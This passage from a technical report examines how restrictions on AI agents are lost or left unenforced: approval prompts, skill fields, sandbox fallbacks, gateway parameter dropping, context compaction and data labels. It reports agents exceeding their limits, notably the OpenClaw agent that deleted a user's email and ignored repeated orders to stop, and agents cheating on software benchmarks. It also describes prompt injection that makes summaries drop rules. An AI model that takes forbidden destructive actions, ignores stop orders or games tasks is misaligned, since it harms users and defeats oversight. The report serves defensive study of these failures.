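u + a(1 − u − r).

With Yan's 40% for a, today's defaults let through 0.607 + 0.4 × 0.386, or about 76% of unwanted calls. (This treats Qwen Code's classifier as if it were a user.) If every host prompted unless a tool was marked safe, the share would fall to 0.054 + 0.4 × 0.939, or about 43%. But if the extra prompts tired users so much that they approved more than 75% of unwanted calls, the gain would disappear. People in Anthropic's test approved about 86%. The two values of a come from very different settings, so this calculation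 is not a forecast, but it shows that adding prompts can let more unwanted calls through.

Tired users also switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the request. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. "Always allow" buttons have a similar effect, because on most hosts they approve every later call to the tool. Li and colleagues describe a user who permanently allows file search while the agent is looking for prices in a sales folder. The same permission later lets the agent search the whole home directory.

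Their remedy, a program called ConLeash, offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only under the sales folder, and prompts again when a call goes outside what the user chose. On 984 recorded tasks, it let through 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded what the user had allowed. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 95.5% of such calls. Running commands in a sandbox also reduces prompts, by 84% in Claude Code according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

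### A declaration that a person was asked

Yao and colleagues propose an addition to MCP that would remove some needless refusals and duplicate questions. A host would declare that it obtains human approval, just as it now declares support for elicitation. A server with a destructive tool could then choose among three responses.

1. If the host declares that a person approves such calls, the server runs the tool.
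2. If the host only relays questions, the server asks the user.
3. If the host does neither, the server returns an error.

A strict server would no longer refuse on the six of the 25 applications that prompt the user but cannot relay questions. This would reduce the number of applications on which it refuses from 18 (72%) to 12 (48%). VS Code users would answer one question instead of two.

The addition would also be safe with older software because it only relaxes a restriction, as `must-understand` does for web caches. An older host would not send the declaration, so a strict server would ask or refuse, as it would without the proposal. An older server would ignore the declaration and behave as it does today.

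The server would still have to rely on the host's declaration. A host might keep sending it after the user had clicked "always allow" or turned prompts off, and the server would run the tool even though nobody had seen the call. The July revision allows a more precise declaration because hosts now send their capabilities with every request. A host could include the declaration only for calls that a person had actually approved.

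## Restrictions that agent programs and gateways do not implement

Operators and users also write their own restrictions, in a settings file or in a request to a model. Such a restriction takes effect only if the receiving software supports it. Kubernetes, which manages clusters of machines, had this problem long before AI agents did.

### A network policy that nothing enforces

Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and by default any pod can connect to any other. A NetworkPolicy is a standard Kubernetes object that limits those connections. For example, a company that keeps customer records in a database pod could write a policy that lets only the billing program connect to it.

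1. The operator submits the policy to the API server, which receives all changes to the cluster.
2. The API server checks the policy's format and stores it.
3. A network plugin, which is separate software, reads the policy and blocks every other connection to the database.

Some plugins never carry out the third step. Flannel, for example, does not support network policies, so they have no effect on a cluster that uses it, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel*. The cluster still silently accepts the policy, according to the reference page *Kubernetes Network Policies*. The operator can list the policy and read it back, but every pod can still reach the customer records.

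Partial support is harder to notice. Kubernetes (2021) acknowledged in a blog post that some plugins implement only a subset of the policy format. For example, some cannot handle rules that refer to a port by name, and others do not work with certain types of IP address. An operator who sees one rule work may wrongly assume that the others do too.

The policy format has no flag to make the cluster refuse a policy it cannot enforce. The operator has to install a plugin that supports policies or use an outside tool to detect missing support. Datadog's *cni plugin does not support network policies* describes a scanner rule that reports a plugin without this support as a medium-severity problem.

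### Ignore, warn or reject

Kubernetes gives operators more choice about fields that the API server does not recognise. If an operator wants to stop a program from changing its own files but misspells the setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem`, the result depends on a request parameter called `fieldValidation`.

| Value | What the API server does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| `Ignore` | Creates the pod without the setting | Nothing unusual |
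| `Warn` | Creates the pod without the setting | A warning about the unknown field |
| `Strict` | Creates nothing | An error |

`Warn`, the server's default (Kubernetes, 2023), lets work continue but still reports the loss. Kubernetes' design proposal, *KEP-2885*, recommended `Strict` as the default for `kubectl`, the command-line tool for managing a cluster. This division makes sense because a person at a keyboard can correct a spelling mistake at once. A deployment script that calls the server directly gets only a warning unless its author requests stricter validation, and that warning may go unread.

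Even `Strict` would accept the network policy on a Flannel cluster, because the API server recognises every field as valid. Validation can detect a misspelled restriction, but it cannot detect that the component meant to enforce a correct one is missing. Both misspelled restrictions and missing enforcement occur in agent software.

### The allowed-tools field in Agent Skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a count of 238,180 unique skills by March 2026. The main file, `SKILL.md`, starts with a header whose optional fields include `allowed-tools`.

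Agent Skills' *Specification* defines the `allowed-tools` field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", and Microsoft uses the same definition for its own agent software. But the field's name suggests a limit, and an online tutorial, *Allowed Tools*, describes it as a "safety boundary" that confines a skill to the actions the user has authorised. The specification also marks the field as experimental and warns that support may vary.

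Suppose a skill for summarising PDF files has the line `allowed-tools: Read`, and its instructions then tell the agent to run a shell command.

| Program | Effect of the field | What decides whether the shell command runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The agent can read files without asking until the user's next message. | The user's ordinary permission settings |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, as of May 2026 | None | The settings of the application built with it |
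| OpenCode | None documented | OpenCode's own permission settings |
| Docker Agent, for a skill that runs in a separate session | The skill gets only the matching tools. | The field itself, which leaves out the shell |

Anthropic states that in Claude Code the `allowed-tools` field does not restrict which tools are available. In its documentation for the SDK, a kit for building agents, it told developers to control tool access in their own code. OpenCode's *Agent Skills* leaves `allowed-tools` out of its list of fields. OpenCode's *Skills*, which covers version 2, says that the program removes the header before giving the instructions to the model, so the model cannot follow the list even as advice. Docker does treat the field as a restriction, but spells it `allowed_tools` in its own configuration format.

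None of the first three programs tells the user that the list did not restrict the skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) attributes the difference to the specification, which defines what an author may declare but not what a program must do with the declaration.

Because the `allowed-tools` field grants permission, a program that ignores it may ask more questions than the author intended but gives the skill no extra power. The greater risk comes from programs that honour it. *Beyond Maliciousness* points out that the pre-approval comes with the skill into every repository that installs it. Claude Code applies it even in an unattended run in a folder that the user has never marked as trusted. An organisation can turn this off with the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting, and the `/status` command then lists each skill whose `allowed-tools` Claude Code has ignored. Few programs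 report ignored declarations in this way.

A skill author who wants to actually restrict tools in Claude Code can use another field, `disallowed-tools`, which removes tools while the skill is active. This field is not part of the Agent Skills standard, so its effect depends on which program runs the skill.

- Claude Code enforces it if the author spells it exactly. It ignores `disallowed_tools`, with an underscore, without reporting an error. If the header has a syntax error, Claude Code loads the skill with no fields set at all.
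- Anthropic's website, claude.ai, rejects the upload with an error, as it does for any field outside the standard.
- OpenCode's documentation from January 2026 specified that it ignores unknown fields.

Refusing the upload is the safest of these results when the extra field is a restriction, but the same check rejects a skill for a harmless extra field.

Two programs can also recognise the same field but differ in how strictly they enforce it. The setting `disable-model-invocation: true` is meant to let only the user start a skill, such as one that deploys software. Claude Code blocks the call if the model tries to start the skill. OpenCode only removes the skill from the list that the model sees, so a caller with the exact identifier can still load it.

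### Sandboxes that cannot start

A coding agent's sandbox uses features of the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. On Linux, it needs a package called bubblewrap. If a developer turns the sandbox on but bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the developer has also changed a second setting, according to Anthropic. On Windows, Claude Code always runs commands unsandboxed outside WSL2, a Linux environment that Windows provides.

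According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, a warning appears when the sandbox cannot start, so the failure would not be silent. The October version describes the same fallback but no longer mentions a warning there. A developer can still check the `/sandbox` panel, which lists missing packages.

The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is unavailable, rather than run without it. If the sandbox is working but a command fails inside it, Claude may still retry that command outside the sandbox. In the ordinary permission mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But if the user already has a rule that allows, for example, every `curl` command, that rule also approves the retry and no prompt appears. To rule out both fallbacks, an organisation also has to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

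The strict setting `failIfUnavailable` prevents Claude Code from starting on an ordinary Windows machine. Anthropic suggests either sending the configuration only to Mac and Linux machines or moving Windows users into WSL2 or a container. The first option keeps everyone working but leaves the Windows users without a sandbox.

Claude Code's feature for hiding passwords and keys has stricter defaults in some cases than in others. A user can give a pattern that identifies the secret part of a file, and sandboxed commands then see a placeholder in its place. If the file is too large to process or is not text, Claude Code blocks access to the whole file. But if the pattern matches nothing, the default on Linux is to let commands read the real file. Anthropic explains that some credentials are legitimately absent, and advises users to choose `deny` if the pattern might have missed a secret.

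When its sandbox is unavailable, Cursor, another coding agent, falls back to a weaker control instead of none. In a Cursor support forum thread titled *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, users reported seeing that message in the command-line version in early 2026. In allowlist mode, only listed commands run without the user's approval. One user's team administrator had enabled the sandbox and disabled network access inside it, so that restriction no longer applied as written. The editor version showed no message, and another user could not tell whether its sandbox was working or it had silently fallen back.

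In 2025, the Linux version of OpenAI's Codex CLI returned an error instead of running a command if the operating system could not enforce the sandbox's rules. The mode that removes the limits is named `danger-full-access`, so users are unlikely to select it by accident.

### Default protections in 40 coding agents

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) checked 40 coding agents for ten features, including network isolation, limits on file paths and a read-only mode. Two researchers and three language models rated each agent on each feature, using documentation and, where available, source code.

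| State of the feature | Combinations |
|---|---|
| On by default, and the user can turn it off | 64 |
| On by default, with no way to turn it off | 32 |
| Available, but off until the user enables it | 109 |
| Absent | 83 |
| Unknown | 112 |

More than half of the 205 confirmed features are therefore off by default. These include 30 instances of automatic approval, one of the ten feature types, and 26 of those are off. Automatic approval removes a protection, so "off" is the cautious default. Without it, 83 of the remaining 175 features (47%) are off by default. Some of these defaults are reasonable. For example, read-only mode is off in 30 of the 31 agents that have it, since people use coding agents mainly to edit code. Action logs are on by default in 20 of the 22 agents that have them, and controls on MCP tools are on in 22 of 29.

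Zhu and colleagues could not settle 53% of the combinations for closed-source agents, compared with 16% for open-source ones. A company that wants the same restrictions on every agent its staff use may therefore be unable to find out whether a particular program has the protection.

### Request parameters that gateways drop

Many applications call AI models through a gateway, which translates requests from one company's format into another's. If the chosen model does not support a parameter, the gateway may drop it. Suppose a content filter asks a model whether to publish a comment, and uses the parameter `response_format` to restrict the reply to a field named `decision` with the value `allow` or `block`. Without that parameter, the model might answer `blocked`, and code that withholds comments only when the answer is exactly `block` would publish the comment.

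The table shows how two gateways and a compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, handled unsupported parameters in 2025.

| Component | What it did by default | What the developer saw | Setting that changed this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | Ignored most unsupported fields, including `response_format` | A normal reply | None. Developers who needed a guaranteed format had to use Claude's own interface. |
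| LiteLLM, a gateway library | Refused the request | An error | `drop_params=True` removed the parameter and sent the rest. |
| OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers | Could choose a provider that ignored the parameter | A normal reply | `require_parameters: true` excluded providers that did not support every parameter. |

LiteLLM's `drop_params` switch therefore suppresses the error for an unsupported parameter, while OpenRouter's switch raises an error where the parameter would otherwise be silently ignored. A developer who sets `drop_params` because one model rejects a minor parameter may also miss the error showing that another model does not support `response_format`.

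Dropping parameters lets the same code call models from several companies, so a developer can switch providers without rewriting every request. The same argument supports the must-ignore rule, and it holds for parameters that only adjust the output. For example, `presence_penalty` discourages a model from returning to the same topics, and a chatbot that loses it still works, though it may be more repetitive. The argument fails for `response_format` in the content filter, because later code relies on that restriction.

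How much a dropped parameter matters depends on the application. Losing `seed`, which makes replies more repeatable, hardly affects a chatbot, but an auditor may need it to reproduce a decision. The developer knows which parameters the application needs, but `require_parameters` applies to every parameter in the request. If the content filter sends `response_format` along with an unimportant `seed`, OpenRouter will exclude a provider that supports `response_format` but not `seed`. A developer who turns on `require_parameters` should leave out any parameter the application can do without.

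## Rules and labels lost when a model rewrites text

Many rules for agents are ordinary sentences in a conversation, and agents regularly have a model rewrite that conversation to shorten it. The new version can leave a rule out even when no parser has failed and no setting is wrong, whereas a gateway drops a parameter because somebody programmed it to. Labels on data, such as "confidential", can disappear in the same way when a model turns labelled documents into new text.

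### How compaction works

Compaction replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter summary. Software measures the history in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Most agents compact in roughly these steps.

1. The host counts the tokens in the history after each turn.
2. When the count reaches a set share of the context window, the host asks a model to summarise the work so far. The share is typically 90–95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
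3. The host puts the summary in place of the older turns. Some programs keep the most recent messages as they were.
4. The model continues from the summary and no longer sees the turns it replaced.
5. When the history fills up again, the next summary draws on the previous one.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rewrite a shop's website and adds, "Don't touch the payments folder."

| What the history contains | Does the agent need it for the next step? | Where else can the agent find it? |
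|---|---|---|
| The goal: rewrite the website | Yes | In the half-finished files |
| Progress: 14 of 30 pages done | Yes | In the half-finished files |
| The rule: leave the payments folder alone | No | Nowhere |

A model that summarises its work so it can continue will probably include the goal and the progress. It can leave out a safety rule without affecting the next page it writes. If the summary omits some of the progress, the model can check the files again, but it has nowhere to look up the rule.

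*Compaction*, from the documentation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, describes a divider in the interface that shows how many tokens a compaction saved. From this, users can see that a compaction happened, but not whether it removed one of their instructions.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, posted that the agent OpenClaw had started deleting her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction when that happened.

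The screenshots show the agent running commands to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue asked what it was doing, then told it three times within about two minutes to stop, but it kept running the commands. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down there.

The explanation is based on Yue's account. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. Accounts of the damage also differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete emails, but a trade fair speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said that it had deleted the entire inbox.

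Compaction also does not explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, since they were only minutes old and OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that OpenClaw has a built-in command, a plain "stop", which Yue's longer messages may not have matched.

After the incident, the agent told Yue it would save her request as a permanent rule, and it edited a memory file named `MEMORY.md`. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file survives compaction, unlike an instruction in the chat. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

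### The inbox test, repeated 100 times

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent could list, read and delete emails. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the host compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", which prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion.

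| Situation | Sessions | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, with the rule in the summary | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| After compaction, with the rule missing | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| After compaction, with the user restating the rule | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions without the rule, so a lost rule does not always lead to harm. The last row is more surprising, because the rule was in the user's latest message. In one session described by Wang and colleagues, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. A summary like that could have conflicted with the restated rule.

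### How many constraints survive

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 "side constraints" of five types. They define side constraints as instructions that govern how an agent does a task without changing the task's goal. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent does | Send nothing until I have seen the draft. |
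| Information | What the agent reveals | Do not mention clients by name. |
| Process | How the agent reaches a result | Check two sources before answering. |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Suggest trains before flights. |
| Output | The form of the text | Keep answers under 100 words. |

The researchers inserted constraints, one at a time, at the start of long histories from three settings: ordinary chats, tool use and online research. Most histories ran to about 100,000 tokens. After each compaction, another model judged whether the new context still contained the constraint.

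On average, 17% of the constraints survived. Two methods that do not ask a language model for a summary, including one that keeps only the last five turns, preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini preserved the most, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Process constraints had the lowest survival rate with every method. Preferences tended to survive more often, but no open-weight summariser preserved more than 36% of any type.

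Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive. With one summariser, retention in the tool-use histories rose from 24% to 38% when the user called the rule important. Rules near the end of the history usually survived more often than rules at the start, and repeating a rule helped up to a point. The length of the history mattered more. Retention was about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew. An agent could therefore compact earlier, but it would then compact more often and have more chances to lose the rule.

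A separate extractor worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copy any constraints into a list. The host then attached the list to each summary.

| Setting | Constraints in the ordinary summary | Constraints in the separate list | Obedience with the summary alone | Obedience with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
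| Online research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Each obedience test offered the model two answers, so 54% is little better than guessing. The extractor took at most 13 seconds to process a 100,000-token history. It probably does better than a summariser because it performs only one task, while a summariser has to fit both the rules and the state of the work into the same short text. Prompting the summariser to pay attention to constraints also helped, but retention in the chat setting stayed below 40%.

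### Constraints in long software tasks

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer work. They ran several models in the coding agent OpenCode on three benchmarks and forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, however often the agent compacted. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one benchmark, where agents reproduce research papers.

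The summaries lost rules that the scores did not measure. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The task has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The host's summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

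| Model that wrote the summary | Rules missing from an average summary, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |

Across these models, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Once a summary omits a rule, nothing in the later history restores it.

If every compaction kept each remaining rule with a probability of 69%, as the first one did, the share left after ten would be

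0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The tenth summaries still contained about 36% of the rules, so the losses are not independent. Opus 4.6 usually keeps most of the rules from one summary to the next, while GPT-5.3-Codex loses all three rules in 80% of its summaries. The average for late summaries also depends on which models summarize often enough to produce them.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the requirements for features, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. This is consistent with summaries mainly recording what an agent needs to finish the job.

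### Whether a missing rule causes a violation

An agent might break a rule after compaction for reasons other than the missing text. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this with seven models and nine short tasks. In one task, a company forbids email to outside addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract draft to an external lawyer. Chen's program detected violations by checking the address in the agent's tool call, so no one had to interpret the reply.

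| Condition | Share of runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The rule is in the full history. | 0% |
| The host has compacted the history. | 30% |
| There was never a rule. | 47% |
| The host puts the exact rule back after compaction. | 0% |

The full experiment had 1,323 runs. In a subset that included runs with text planted to affect the summary, no agent broke a rule that the summary had kept, while 38% broke one that it had dropped. Chen also edited summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when it was removed from the summary and in none when it was restored.

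The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent's test results may therefore no longer hold if its operator later switches to a cheaper summariser.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary policies that only the company would know, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and follow them without a reminder. A safety test that covers only those norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

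The rise in violations also depended on where the rule was stored. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message (the operator's standing instructions), which the host did not compact. They rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message and by 45 when it was a memory entry in the history. A file like `MEMORY.md` therefore helps only if the host reloads it after compacting.

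Putting the exact rule back, which Chen calls pinning, added about 47 tokens. Agents completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the ordinary history, so pinning did not make them overcautious. Pinning requires a rule that the host can find and quote, so it does not cover unwritten expectations. Chen also found that an attacker who controls text the agent reads can make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

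### Reconciling the results

The studies report very different survival rates.

| Study and material | Who wrote the summaries | Constraints that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted constraints | Mostly open-weight models | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, 126 constraints already present in coding tasks | The same kinds of summariser | At most 28.6% |
| Chen, 81 compactions that three models judged | Models with a tight word limit | 22% |
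| Salle and colleagues, first compaction in ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Models used in Claude Code | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a constraint. The 81% includes feature requirements, which describe the task itself and which Wang and colleagues exclude. In the same sessions, about 64% of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone survived, close to the 69% for ProgramBench.

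The rest probably comes from weaker summarisers and harsher conditions. When Chen cut the limit on a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues built each chat history by combining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably assume that a rule from the first one no longer applied. Combining conversations cannot fully explain the losses, because retention was also very low in their research histories, each of which came from a single session.

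When capable models from early 2026 do real work, one compaction probably loses about a third of the instructions about how to work and what to avoid. Newer models may do better, judging by the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

The evidence that losing rules causes harm comes from staged tasks with a single tempting request. In Salle and colleagues' long software tasks, cheating started before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it began. An agent that is already cheating may also be less likely to repeat the rule in its summary.

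### Rules that are still present but fade

A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. In Gamage's study of prohibitions, Mistral Large 3 increasingly broke a ban on bullet points, even though there was no compaction. The agent read the rules from a file in its second turn, and they stayed in its context, which never grew beyond about 35,000 tokens. The number of tokens predicted failures, while the number of turns made little difference. One model, Gemma 4 31B, was almost unaffected.

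A model may break a rule because compaction or some other step deleted it from the input, or because the model received the rule but did not follow it. These failures look the same from outside, but an operator can tell them apart by checking whether the rule appears in the exact text that the host sent to the model.

Chen tried to rule out fading by giving GLM-5.1 the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, and the model never broke it. This shows that deletion is enough to cause violations, but the history was too short to show what happens at the lengths Gamage tested.

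A larger context window delays compaction, which helps prevent deletion, but it may make fading worse because the rule sits among more text. Repeating the rule near the end of the context counters both problems. Gamage found that compliance recovered when the host repeated the rules before the model usually began to fail, which was at about 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and 11 for Mistral Large 3. These were formatting rules, so the figures may not apply to rules about passwords or payments.

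### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Companies also use labels to attach rules to documents. In Microsoft 365, an email can have a sensitivity label such as "confidential", and a data loss prevention policy can bar the Copilot assistant from processing emails with that label. In January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault in which Copilot Chat summarised such emails anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes the company's notice that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing messages "with a confidential label applied".

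A code error caused the Copilot fault, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not the inbox. In a statement carried by the radio station WFMD, Microsoft said the user had written the emails, which suggests that Copilot mostly showed people their own words. But a sent email can also quote the messages it answers. Microsoft had deployed a fix by the time TechRadar reported the fault.

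The labels were in place throughout and only the enforcement of the rule failed, so a company that checked its labels and policies would have found both correct. A label can also be lost when enforcement works, because a summary of a confidential email is a new piece of text. Unless some program labels the summary, nothing marks it as confidential for the next program that reads it.

### Taking the strictest label

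Label propagation answers that question with a fixed rule: an output takes the strictest label among its inputs. If the labels are ordered public < internal < confidential, then

label(output) = max(label(input 1), …, label(input n)),

and an input whose label is missing or unknown counts as confidential. The ADEPT system that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975 applied the same idea to new files. The rule does not require any program to understand the text, because it looks only at the labels.

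Suppose an agent prepares a note about a product launch.

| Step | Label of the new material | Label of the agent's work so far |
|---|---|---|
| It reads a press release that gives the launch date. | Public | Public |
| It reads the project plan. | Internal | Internal |
| It reads a spreadsheet with no label. | Unknown, so confidential | Confidential |
| It writes, "The launch is on 4 May." | | Confidential |

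The finished note contains only a date from the press release, but it is now confidential. If another agent reads it tomorrow, everything that agent writes afterwards will be confidential too.

The rule's main drawback is that labels can only rise, because adding an input can raise the maximum but never lower it. If 5% of a company's documents are confidential and an agent reads 50 at random, the chance that its work is still labeled below confidential is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Labels rise faster when the system treats unknown ones as strict. If everything ends up confidential, people may stop taking the label seriously or ask an administrator to switch the system off.

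Labels can also record how trusted a text is, and the output then gets the lowest trust level of any input. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that when compaction merges many turns into one summary, a single untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. They list several ways to limit this.

- Summarise trusted and untrusted turns separately.
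- Record the source of each claim instead of one label for the whole summary.
- Replace old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising them.
- Keep untrusted results in named variables, so that the model handles the name and never reads the contents.

In the launch example, recording the source of each claim would let the note stay public, since its only claim came from the press release. But some program has to identify each source, and a model can make mistakes doing this, whereas taking the maximum label needs only a comparison. A company can also let an authorised person lower a label after checking the text, which is reliable but slow.

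### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

A host that tracks both kinds of label can guard against Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication by allowing any two and intervening before all three are combined. For instance, it could keep two switches for each session, both off at the start.

| Agent's step | Private data read? | Untrusted content read? | Host's response |
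|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a supplier's web page | No | Yes | Allow |
| Sends the supplier a question | No | Yes | Allow |
| Opens the payroll file | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Sends the supplier another question | Yes | Yes | Block, or ask the user |

The web page might contain a hidden instruction to send out salaries. The host does not have to detect that instruction, because it stops the last step whatever the page contained. Like other labels, the switches stay on for the rest of the session once they are set. An assistant that handles both email and web searches will soon have both switches on, and the user must then approve every outgoing message, including harmless ones.

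For this to work, the host needs information about which results are private and which are untrusted. MCP hints describe tools, not the data a particular call returns, so an email tool has the same hints whether it returns a newsletter or a payslip. SEP-1913, a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, would let servers supply this information. It was one of the five annotation proposals still open in March 2026, and until the maintainers accept it, hosts have no standard labels for private or untrusted results.

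Even with an accepted standard, the host would have to decide how to treat servers that send no labels. If servers label data as unevenly as they annotate tools, treating every missing label as strict would turn both switches on almost at once, while ignoring missing labels would leave them off when they are needed. The host's code would also have to store the labels separately from the conversation, because a label written into the text could disappear at the next compaction.

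### Memories that lose their limits

Many agents save facts from one session to use in later ones. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied whether these memories keep the limits that come from their source. If a user says, "I live in Seattle," an agent may reasonably update the user's profile. If the claim comes from somebody else's report, it should not change the profile without asking. But a memory system may store "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases.

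Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in who had supplied a fact or decision. They ran the conversations through seven methods for writing memories, most based on widely used memory systems, and tested each method with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory presented a claim as more authoritative than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of the relevant claims.

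The 48 of 49 figure measures how widespread the fault is, not how often it occurs. On average, the systems left out 74% of the claims that lacked the user's authority, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and kept 17.8% without them. About two-thirds of the claims they kept (17.8 out of 26.0) had lost their limits. A system that remembers more will make this error more often unless it also records sources. When the researchers had the models keep every relevant claim, the error rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the source lowered it to 9.9%.

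In the next test, agents received a memory and a request that depended on it. The requested action was permitted only if the user had supplied the fact in the memory.

| What the agent received | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
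| The claim with the strictest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When given only the bare claim, agents took forbidden actions about as often as permitted ones because they could not tell them apart. In the last row, where labels could only become stricter, applying the strictest label in the conversation prevented nearly all forbidden actions but also nearly all permitted ones. Labelling each memory by its own source avoided most of this unnecessary blocking.

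Zhan and colleagues also tested a complete system in which a model identified the message behind each memory and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while completed tasks stayed at about 40%. The only such system they tested used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the memories and act on them, and weaker models may not obey the labels as well. GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the forbidden actions even when the bare claim came with a correct label, because the label was just text that the model could follow or ignore. A policy check outside the model could compare the label with the requested action and block the call.

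## Agreeing in advance on which rules both sides support

A label or flag travels with the data, so a sender usually finds out only afterwards, if at all, that the receiver could not apply it. With capability negotiation, two programs first exchange details of the optional features and rules they support.

1. Each side lists what it supports, either when they connect or with every request.
2. Each side checks the other's list for the rules it needs.
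3. If an entry is missing, the side that needs it either stops with an error or falls back to behaviour that both sides share.

Negotiation lets the sender hold back a message if the receiver doesn't support its rules, whereas a must-understand flag makes the receiver refuse a message it already has. Negotiation protects a restriction only if somebody checks the list of rules the receiver supports and, if the restriction is missing, does not carry on without it.

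### A login protection that servers may ignore

OAuth is a standard that lets an app use someone's account at another company without learning the password. The user approves the request in a browser, an authorization server sends the app a code, and the app exchanges the code for an access token. On a phone, a malicious app can register for the same kind of link as the real app, intercept the code and exchange it for a token. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal report in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (2015) that attackers have done this. Their remedy, PKCE, ties the code to the app that requested it.

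1. For each login, the app generates a long random secret called the verifier.
2. It sends the server a hash of the verifier, called the challenge.
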